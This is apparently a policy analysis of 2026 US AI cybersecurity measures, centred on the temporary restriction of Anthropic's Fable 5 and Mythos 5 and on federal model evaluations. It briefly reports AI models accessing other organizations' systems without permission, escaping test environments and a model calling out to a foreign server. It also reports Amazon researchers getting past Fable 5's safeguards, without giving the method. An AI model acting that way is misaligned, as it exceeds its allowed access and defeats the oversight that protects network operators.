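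The public has not seen the framework's text. Nolan's sources said it covers closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define those abilities or risks. Under the framework, developers should submit models that are nearly ready for release. It reportedly restricts access to the model during the review, even for the developer's own staff. It appears to leave out open models.

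If the plan does leave out open models, it gives defenders less of a head start. Nobody can withdraw an open model after release, so defenders need time to prepare for it at least as much as for a closed one. The government cannot make a Chinese company participate, but it could have invited American developers of open models.

The government already had early access to models before the order. The Commerce Department had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and on May 5 it announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under such agreements, developers often give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models can do (NIST, 2026). The order added a classified threshold, let the NSA decide which models cross it, and gave the government a part in choosing which defenders get early access.

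According to Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), the framework was still unpublished by mid-October, and it was unclear which models it covered and whether it allowed developers to share them with foreign governments. Businesses were eager to become trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread confusion about the program.

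Some secrecy is reasonable. If the test were published, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a list of partners would show attackers where to look for the model. But this does not justify hiding basic rules, such as how a company applies to be a partner or how long its access lasts. A utility needs to know whether it will get a head start before it can plan to use one.

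### NSPM-11 and the protection of models

Three days after the order, Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that replaced Biden's NSM-25 and directs national security agencies to make the most advanced frontier models widely available to their staff. This could help both the staff who defend military networks and those who break into foreign ones.

The memorandum also supports the order's plan more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service, it tells the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure their data centers and advanced AI, possibly through information sharing, joint testing and technical support. If a foreign intelligence service stole a covered frontier model before its release, defenders could lose their whole lead without knowing it.

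### Too weak or too intrusive

Participation is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major developers stay out, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. A longer review would delay trusted partners, who cannot start using a model to fix their systems while only the government has it.

Other critics think the government has taken too much power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and predicted that it would be more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's rules. The Cato Institute (2026) objected that the public would not learn the criteria or the reasoning behind decisions. Smaller developers fear that customers will prefer models that appear to have government approval. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that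 officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and that a coalition from the left and right wanted the framework published.

Supporters of stricter rules also objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know what is in it. Representative Lori Trahan wanted frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions people could see and question. In September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework, according to *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026).

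The administration replies that it works with companies instead of regulating them from above. *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the White House fact sheet for the order, stresses the ban on compulsory licensing and quotes officials as saying they were not "picking winners and losers". Even with the ban, a bank that gets a model weeks before its competitors benefits from the government's choice of partners.

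The title of an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order a voluntary framework with mandatory implications. Events soon supported that description. Later in the month that Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to take its strongest models offline for several weeks. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. In July, two people told CNBC that the administration was dictating which companies could use the newest models, although a White House official said that it does not approve private companies' releases.

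## The June 2026 restriction on Anthropic's models

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two newest models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order meant to get powerful AI models to defenders early. That order asked developers to cooperate voluntarily, but Commerce used its legal power over exports to impose a restriction that Anthropic had to follow.

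### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic had released both models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9. They share the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, only to partners in Project Glasswing for defensive work. When someone asked Fable 5 for help with a cybersecurity task, smaller AI systems called classifiers usually blocked the request, and an older model, Opus 4.8, answered instead.

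The Commerce letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality immediately, so it turned off both models for everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

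On June 26, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). About 200 firms had had access to Mythos earlier that month (Wingrove and Metz, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, 2026), so many partners still had to wait. Lutnick's letter did not mention Fable 5. On June 30 he ended the license requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

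Fable 5 came back with a new classifier. Anthropic said it blocked the reported way around the safeguards in over 99% of cases, but also blocked more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company made four commitments to the government:

- earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, so that officials could test both
- quick warnings about serious misuse, and participation in the new vulnerability clearinghouse
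- staff and computing power for joint research
- work toward a voluntary security standard for the whole industry

Anthropic described these as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals, so it is unclear which Lutnick required. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) adds that nobody outside the talks knew how Anthropic had handled foreign nationals' access. Anthropic's announcement included no nationality checks, and foreign nationals could use Fable 5 again. The order probably referred to nationality mainly because Commerce has power over exports but not domestic releases.

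### The stated and reported reasons

The formal reason in Lutnick's letter was that officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Reuters, which saw a copy (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Dawn, 2026). Anthropic complained that the letter contained no details of the threat.

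Press reports and officials gave two more specific reasons. One was that someone had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to several outlets cited in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, warned senior officials the day before the order, after Amazon's researchers obtained information that Fable 5 was supposed to withhold. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, publicly confirmed a warning from a "trusted partner" but did not name Amazon.

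The two sides disagree about what happened next. Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that he refused. Officials told Politico that they imposed the controls as a last resort, after hours of requests. A source familiar with Anthropic told Nolan that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and no earlier warning of a national security threat.

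The other reason was suspected access to Mythos by a group linked to China. It rests on weaker evidence. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, attributes it to one unnamed person and could not establish which group it was or how it gained access. Anthropic said the White House had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the restriction.

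Later reports pointed to SK Telecom, South Korea's largest wireless carrier. Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* cites a Washington Post account that the government approved 111 organizations for Mythos 5, then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. Anthropic took several days to name them, and the list included a Korean telecom company. According to The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, SK Telecom denied any ties to China. The company employed seven people there, although its parent group has large Chinese interests.

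Tom's Hardware, citing Wired, reports that Anthropic cut off SK Telecom's access at the White House's request before anyone threatened export controls. If SK Telecom was the China-linked group, the restriction did not further limit its access. The episode may still have made officials doubt Anthropic's choice of partners.

Each reason alone explains only part of the order well. A way around Fable 5's safeguards matters little for Mythos 5, because Anthropic controlled that model mainly by choosing who could use it. An unsuitable Mythos partner is no reason to withdraw Fable 5. Officials who believed both reports would have had grounds to restrict both models.

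Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said CAISI did such assessments. But a person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, and Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". If those accounts are right, the officials who acted within three days of the release must have had a reason other than CAISI's view of the safeguards.

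### How dangerous the finding was

Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and exposed none of the abilities that made Mythos unusual. In its own tests, several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also obtained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tested could produce it.

Anthropic had a stake in this conclusion, but some outside experts supported it. Alex Stamos, who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the results did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who saw Amazon's findings, said they concerned defensive work, not mass exploitation, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

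The administration answered that the underlying model mattered more than this one result. An official told Axios that other models on the market had not reached Mythos's level of ability. Sacks, quoted in New Kerala (2026), found it hard to see how a way into a "cyber weapon" could not be serious, given that Anthropic itself had warned about Mythos. This argument has some force, because a method that exposes little today might lead someone to a better one. But Anthropic had said at the launch that no developer could make a model's safeguards perfect. It argued that if every minor gap justified a recall, no company could release a frontier model.

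A calculation with invented numbers shows why the size of the gap mattered so much. Suppose each defender who uses a model with safeguards prevents one break-in a year, and each attacker who uses it causes nine that no other model would have made possible. Public access then reduces break-ins as long as fewer than 10% of users are attackers. In general, if each defender prevents *d* break-ins and each attacker causes *a*, public access reduces break-ins as long as attackers make up less than *d* ÷ (*d* + *a*) of users.

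If attackers find a narrow gap and cause ten break-ins each, the limit falls only from 10% to about 9%. If they get past all the safeguards and cause 99 each, it falls to 1%. In both cases honest defenders would still face the safeguards, so they would gain no more than before. Anthropic was in effect saying that *a* had hardly changed, while the administration feared that it had risen a great deal or soon would.

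### Five decisions about access

The government and Anthropic made five decisions that month about who should have such models. Each presupposes something different about the offense-defense balance.

| Decision | Who gets access | What it presupposes |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409, June 2 | Chosen defenders first, the public later | Defenders can use a lead to fix flaws before attackers find them |
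| Anthropic's release, June 9 | Mythos 5 for partners, Fable 5 for everyone | With safeguards, public access does more good than harm |
| Commerce's letter, June 12 | No foreign nationals; in practice, nobody | Attackers' access would do more harm than defenders' loss |
| Partial clearance, June 26 | Mythos 5 for more than 100 US institutions | Chosen defenders gain more than a leak or misuse is likely to cost |
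| End of the controls, June 30 | Fable 5 for everyone, Mythos 5 still for partners | With the new safeguards, public access again does more good than harm |

Officials acted as if attackers' access to the models was a greater danger than defenders' loss of it, at least until Anthropic had dealt with the problem. Under the letter of June 12, foreign defenders lost access. The letter did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but by Sacks's account officials had already asked Amodei to fix Fable 5 or withdraw it, and they then left Mythos 5 unavailable to American companies for two weeks.

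The restriction is consistent with the June 2 order if officials thought a short interruption would do defenders little harm. They may also have used it mainly to make Anthropic negotiate, in which case it is weaker evidence of whether they thought AI helps attackers or defenders more. Some observers suspected that the restriction was retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, but Sacks denied that it was.

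Mythos 5 became available again before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards and was better at hacking. Officials could decide who used Mythos 5, whereas anyone could use Fable 5. They evidently trusted a list of approved users more than software that tries to recognize harmful requests.

### Effects on security firms, agencies and allies

Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that many companies with access to Mythos had been using it to find vulnerabilities and test defensive procedures. She thought the shutdown left less time to prepare before attackers made full use of frontier AI. She also warned that a nationality rule could split security teams, which often include foreign engineers.

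None of these accounts measures the harm, for example by counting flaws that stayed unpatched. Losing Fable 5 probably mattered little for security work, since the model passed most such requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available. And if weaker models could find the same flaws, as Anthropic argued in its own defense, defenders could use those models too. Losing Mythos 5 was more serious, though partners had had it for only three days.

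Parts of the NSA also lost access to Mythos 5, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026), although the agency may have been able to keep using earlier versions. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) says that Anthropic's engineers reportedly help the NSA use Mythos in operations against adversaries. The restriction, which was aimed at foreign attackers, may therefore have briefly hindered US operations against them. The administration had also been discussing giving CISA full access to Mythos, and Defense One (2026) expected the shutdown to complicate such plans.

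The order affected US allies more than US institutions. Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, but withdrew the offer days later because of the order. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that many allied governments were already using Mythos to look for flaws in critical systems. The June 26 clearance covered only US institutions. Even after the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the US government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5.

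Just Security also points to a contradiction with NSPM-11, which Trump had signed a week before the restriction. That memorandum says no company should be able to switch off an AI system that American forces depend on, but the government made Anthropic do the same thing to allies. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the restriction showed the danger of relying on American models.

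### Wide access or restricted access

Nearly 150 security leaders signed a letter that Stamos organized, asking the administration to lift the restriction. They said the government had taken "the best models away from defenders" without any real risk to justify it. Edgard Capdevielle, who heads the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that restrictions create "a massive imbalance" because they bind defenders but not attackers. That is true of attackers who already have a comparable model, but much less so of those who would have to get one from Anthropic.

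Ferren makes the fullest argument for wide access in *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*. He believes AI can shift the balance toward defenders, but only if as many of them as possible have it, "even if malicious actors also gain access along the way". He compares this to open-source software and bug bounties, which reveal flaws but make everyone safer over time. He includes allies among the defenders, partly because American bases in Japan depend on local power and water. He would still restrict China's access to advanced chips.

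Ferren cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind the best American ones. Eighteen days is a fifth of a three-month lead and about 7% of an eight-month one. That is a real loss, but only for defenders who patch quickly enough to have used those days.

A restriction is easier to justify when the harm it might prevent is hard to reverse. Commerce could restore defenders' access to the models after 18 days, but it could not undo a break-in at a hospital or recover what a foreign rival had learned by copying a model's answers. That justifies a short pause while officials check a credible warning, but it does not explain why the pause had to cover close allies, or why trusted American defenders had to wait two weeks for Mythos 5 when the reported gap was in Fable 5.

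A restriction loses value as other developers catch up, and experts expected some in China to do so soon, according to *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026).

The restriction may make American models less useful to defenders in the long term. Stamos said the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", and others feared that companies would remove useful abilities to avoid punishment. Fable 5's new classifier gives this worry some support, since it blocks more legitimate programming work than the old one did.

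### The power behind the voluntary order

Commerce's legal authority was doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated use of a model over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department's export bureau had said that remote use of software generally is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the bureau didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

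Kessler told the House committee that the letter had not needed formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy Departments, which review ordinary export licenses. He also said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the path in Trump's June order. The order bans compulsory licensing, but a developer that declines to take part must now consider that Commerce might restrict its model.

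A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government feared that developers would stop sharing models with a government that might use the results against them. Anthropic instead promised to share more. On the day of the order, it had said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The administration had dropped Biden's rule requiring developers to report their safety tests long before then, and Congress had not replaced it.

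## The September 2026 White House accord and the claim to be buying time

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which took a purely voluntary approach to AI safety. The Commerce Department had lifted its restriction on Anthropic's models three months earlier.

"Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. In an order issued the same day, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), Trump told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged (Dickey, *AI by any other name?*). AI developers normally use the word for a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities, and some agencies were still writing "AI" in December (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes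 confusion among federal agencies*, 2026).

### What the six companies promised

Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The accord had no deadlines, but officials and the companies agreed on some at a meeting on December 3. Stan (2026) lists these deadlines in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

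| Layer | Date set on December 3 |
|---|---|
| Internal controls on what models can do and how they behave | Plan and timetable by December 31, 2026; minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team to check that the controls work | Formed by December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Hired by December 31, 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Companies "will aim" to hold a meeting by January 31, 2027 |

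Two of the commitments concern cyber risk, and both are in the first layer. Companies should monitor their models for dangerous abilities, including in cybersecurity, and ensure the models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Mascellino connects the second commitment to recent disclosures by three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organizations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had reported models that reached beyond their test environments.

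No criminal or spy was directing the model in these incidents, so they do not fit the usual contest between attackers and defenders. Better controls could make such accidents rarer, which would help everyone who runs a network. Those controls would do much less to stop a criminal who deliberately uses a model to break in, and they would not affect foreign models. The word "unintended" also leaves companies free to build models that hack on instruction, for example in the operations against foreign networks that the White House promised in its March strategy.

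Trump expected law enforcement and intelligence agencies to deal with people who misuse AI. "I believe we are going to nab them," he told reporters, naming the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord implies that frontier models can do serious damage to computer systems, but not that they help attackers more than defenders. None of its four layers is about using AI for defense.

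The government has no means of enforcing the accord, which Trump called "morally binding". Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the signers accepted that turning the steps into law might make sense later. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

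The December dates made the accord more concrete, but they do not fully answer Pascal. Companies must hire an auditor a month before they need to have any minimum standards, and Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. Each company sets its own standards, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company meets standards that are too low. The signers did agree to meet regularly to work out shared standards, which would help if those standards were demanding and public.

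The officials at the December meeting belonged to the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

### Buying time for old systems

Other officials talked that autumn about the defenders whom the accord left out. On September 10, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told a conference in Washington that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure" (Starks, 2026, *Governments ‘buying time’ in race between innovation, security, national cyber director says*). He wanted to keep the technology away from adversaries while operators secured their systems, and warned that a side that fell behind would find it much harder to catch up.

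Cairncross evidently thought that the strongest models would help attackers a great deal, at least until defenders had prepared. The early access that the White House arranged in its June order rests on the same belief. It is uncertain how much time such measures give defenders. That same week, US agencies accused Chinese companies of trying to distill American models, which means training their own models on the answers of better ones. If distillation works, defenders will have less time to prepare.

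Cairncross also argued that in finding flaws and writing code, AI had "dragged to the surface" existing problems rather than created new ones. He said these problems had lasted for decades because organizations had neglected basic security. Jason Bilnoski of the FBI similarly said the solutions were not new. Nick Andersen, CISA's acting director, agreed about the neglect but sounded far more worried. He told the audience that without "very serious, very significant changes in quick succession", they would have to explain to their families why they had not done enough.

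Cairncross was right that many of the flaws are old, but their age is not very reassuring. A flaw that did little harm for twenty years because nobody could find it becomes an emergency once any competent attacker can find it with AI, even if the code has not changed. Age does offer some hope in the longer term, because if AI mostly exposes a large but limited stock of past mistakes, defenders can eventually work through them, provided that new software contains fewer.

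### Basic security and the best models

On September 29, a few hours before the companies signed the accord, Cairncross emphasized a different remedy. He said the government was working to get AI models to infrastructure operators "as quickly as possible" so they could secure their systems, according to *US is looking to weave AI into critical infrastructure for cybersecurity* (Starks, 2026). At the same event, he called for incentives to replace aging equipment that its makers no longer support, and admitted this was a less "sexy" subject.

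Basic security and access to the best models are compatible, but they address different shortages. Basic security means knowing which machines are on the network, requiring a second login check, installing patches and retiring old equipment. Much of it works without AI, and some of it protects against flaws that nobody has found yet. For example, once a hospital replaces an old machine, attackers can't exploit that machine's undiscovered flaws. The best models mainly help defenders find flaws and write fixes.

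Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments gain six months. A bank and a rural hospital each find 50 flaws a month. The bank has enough staff to fix 200 a month, but the hospital has enough to fix only 10.

| Invented case | Flaws the bank fixes in six months | Flaws the hospital fixes in six months |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 300 | 60 |
| A model that finds four times as many flaws | 1,200 | 60 |
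| Twice the capacity to fix flaws | 300 | 120 |

An organization can fix flaws only as fast as it can both find and repair them. A model that finds more flaws therefore greatly helps a bank that can repair more than it finds, but it doesn't help a hospital that already finds more than it can repair, unless the model also does some of the repairs. Some of the first users of Anthropic's Mythos were large banks, the kind of organization that could benefit most from it.

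Of the two remedies, spreading the best models costs little, since officials have to decide only who gets access and when, while improving basic security at small utilities and hospitals takes money for equipment and staff. The administration had started pilot programs for rural hospitals and water systems, but most of its new measures that year concerned models and the flaws they find.

AI also creates some problems that older security practice does not cover. Cairncross told business leaders that they needed to know which AI agents ran on their systems and in their supply chains, and what those agents could access. An agent with too many permissions is like a careless employee with too many, so part of the remedy is familiar. But an agent can misread an instruction and act on it within seconds, before anyone notices.

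### The senators' letter

On November 17, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and Mike Rounds, the Republican chair of a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity, wrote to Clayton that AI was making it much easier to find and exploit flaws and that "our defenses are not keeping pace" (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026). They gave slow patching as a main reason, since testing and installing a fix across connected systems "can take weeks or months".

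The senators' diagnosis is better than some of their evidence. They cited four developments:

- AI had uncovered serious, decades-old flaws in PHP, software that runs millions of websites, and governments and companies had shut down sites to patch them.
- Banks had found AI agents in customers' accounts and sometimes could not tell whether the customers had sent them.
- Attacks in Japan had led to large leaks of data.
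- A Chinese model had tried to connect to a server in China during a security test.

The attacks in Japan most directly support the senators' claim about attackers. Some of the agents in bank accounts may have been working for the customers, and the senators acknowledged that the test of the Chinese model did not establish deliberate malice. The PHP case supports both sides. AI found flaws that people had missed for decades, but website owners then had to choose between staying exposed and going offline.

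Clayton described the same difficulty on television that day. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that he attributed recent outages at banks, technology companies and airlines to the rush to patch flaws that defenders had found with AI. He said institutions were taking systems down to upgrade them, and some were "not coming back as expected". If he was right, defenders were installing patches faster than before but disrupting their own services in the process. That is a reason for operators to be careful, and for the government to help them test patches as well as urging them to hurry.

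The senators asked for AI tools that find flaws, test fixes and block attacks. They wanted CISA to help get these tools to hospitals, utilities and small businesses as well as the largest companies. They also asked for ways to protect exposed systems immediately. For instance, a filter that blocks a known attack before it reaches an unpatched machine could end much of the exposure while the operator tests the patch. They also wanted NIST to write security standards for defensive AI agents, which might exceed their instructions or introduce dangerous code.

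The senators' most useful proposal was a national contest to show that AI can reduce the time from the discovery of a critical flaw to "effective protection". DARPA's contest had measured the time only until a patch was written. The senators would measure it until federal systems and infrastructure were safer, with NIST independently measuring the results. They also asked for assigned responsibilities, milestones and resources, most of which the March strategy lacked. The dates that the task force announced on December 3 concerned only the AI companies' own controls and did not address these requests.

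### Cairncross's departure

Two days after the letter, news broke that Cairncross was leaving the government. Geller (2026) reported in *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* that he had lost favor as he "clashed with other officials over AI security". His public statements do not explain the dispute. In September he had agreed with the FBI and CISA about the importance of basic security and praised the administration's work to get models to infrastructure operators. It would be a guess to say that he lost an argument about whether AI favors attackers or about which remedy to prefer.

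The effect on the government's organization is clearer. *U.S. cyber leadership vacuum meets the AI era* (Sabin, 2026) reports that within a week Clayton was also acting National Cyber Director. He kept his posts as intelligence director and head of the AI task force. Combining the three jobs might speed up decisions, but it also made one person responsible for both spies, who benefit from flaws in foreign systems, and defenders, who want the same flaws fixed. An administration official told Sabin that Clayton would be acting cyber director only until the Senate confirmed Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, whom Trump planned to nominate.

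CISA still had only an acting director, and Trump's nominee to lead it faced opposition from both parties. A former senior official told Sabin that constant turnover had left the country with "no cyber leadership team in place". The White House replied that the president had made cybersecurity a top priority and had created the task force. CISA was at least growing again, and if the policy is to buy time, hiring is part of how that time would be used. The agency had about 400 candidates in hiring or clearance and planned at least 600 more hires.

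### An early warning about encryption

The next warning concerned encryption, which keeps data secret by relying on mathematical problems that take too long to solve. A large quantum computer could solve some of them quickly, so NIST has published replacement standards designed to resist one. On December 2, the NSA urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant encryption, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026).

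The hurry was due to AI rather than progress in quantum computing. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI explained in *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had told the government first, and withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. On December 3 the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

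The NSA's call was an early warning of the kind the June order was meant to make possible. Defenders learned that they needed to move without attackers learning how to exploit the weaknesses. Defenders also had a replacement available already, which they usually lack with software flaws. They still had to install it, which is slow because the machines at both ends of a connection must support the new method.

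The harm from delay is also harder to undo than with an ordinary flaw, because a spy can record encrypted messages now and read them years later, once the encryption can be broken. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency's messages must stay secret for ten years and that attackers learn to break its encryption five years from now. If the agency takes three years to switch to new encryption, the attackers will be able to read everything they recorded in those three years, whereas switching in one year would limit them to the first year's messages. The companies have not disclosed whether their findings would allow this, but the possibility is a good reason to hurry even if nobody can use the weaknesses today.

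The warning had a drawback, because it told foreign governments and other AI developers that there were weaknesses to find. Two companies had already found some separately, so a third might well do the same, and the head start could be short.

The unpublished findings are separate from the work on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on November 30. Lattices are the mathematical structures behind some of the new quantum-resistant standards. One of Anthropic's four papers describes a new way to attack certain lattice problems with a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack does not break the US standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organizations to continue switching to the new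 standards. A serious break in those standards would have been a reason to wait, whereas weaknesses in the old encryption are a reason to switch faster.

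## What the government's own tests and threat assessments found

The NSA's call in December 2026 for a faster switch to new encryption was based on discoveries by two AI companies. Federal agencies also had their own evidence. The Commerce Department had been testing models' hacking abilities since 2024, US agencies had tried Anthropic's Mythos on classified systems, and the intelligence community reported on foreign threats every year. Most of this evidence is about attacks, and little of it compares how much AI helps attackers with how much it helps defenders.

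### Commerce's tests of AI models

In late 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, worked with its British counterpart to test two American models before their release. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. The next month, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) examined OpenAI's o1 in the first three. According to NIST, the institutes had limited time with each model, ran separate tests, and gave the developers their findings before release. Both models are now far behind the best ones, so these tests matter mainly as the start of federal work on the subject.

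The evaluations CAISI published in 2025 and 2026 mostly examined Chinese models and used American ones for comparison. The first, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, came out in September 2025 and compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The American models' lead was widest in software engineering and cybersecurity, where the best of them solved over 20% more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates".

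Three later evaluations give more detailed cyber scores. CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 (CAISI, 2026). That July, UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers Moonshot's next model.

| Published | Test | Best Chinese result | Best American result |
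|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | CVE-Bench | Kimi K2 Thinking, 50.5% | Opus 4, 66.7% |
| December 2025 | Cybench | Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V3.1, 40% | GPT-5, 73.5% |
| May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | DeepSeek V4 Pro, 32% | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| July 2026 | ExploitBench, flaws exploited fully | Kimi K3, 0 of 41 | Leading models, 20 of 41 on average |
| July 2026 | The Last Ones, steps completed out of 32 | Kimi K3, 17 on average | Leading models, 28.5 on average |

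Cybench and CTF-Archive-Diamond consist of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find a hidden piece of text. CVE-Bench tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web applications. ExploitBench gives a model one of 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets toward running its own code on the target. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

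American models led on every test, but the size of their lead varied widely. The gap between GPT-5 and Opus 4, both American, varied too. They scored almost the same on CVE-Bench, but GPT-5 was 27 points ahead on Cybench. A single benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous or useful a model is.

### How far behind the Chinese models were

The lag between American and Chinese models limits the head start American defenders can get. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the best American models. DeepSeek's own results implied a lag of about two months.

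CAISI used a method from school testing, in which a student's ability and a question's difficulty share one scale. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with this probability:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model therefore has an even chance at a task whose difficulty matches its ability. On CAISI's published scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds on any task were about 12 times DeepSeek V4's. On a task where DeepSeek V4 had an even chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed more than nine times in ten.

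CAISI's estimate is more credible than DeepSeek's, because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that are not public. But the estimate measures general ability, and cybersecurity counted for only a fifth of the score. The other subjects included mathematics, where DeepSeek V4 did nearly as well as the American models. CAISI also inferred DeepSeek V4's cyber score from a subset of the tasks. That score matched GPT-5.4 mini's, a smaller and cheaper American model.

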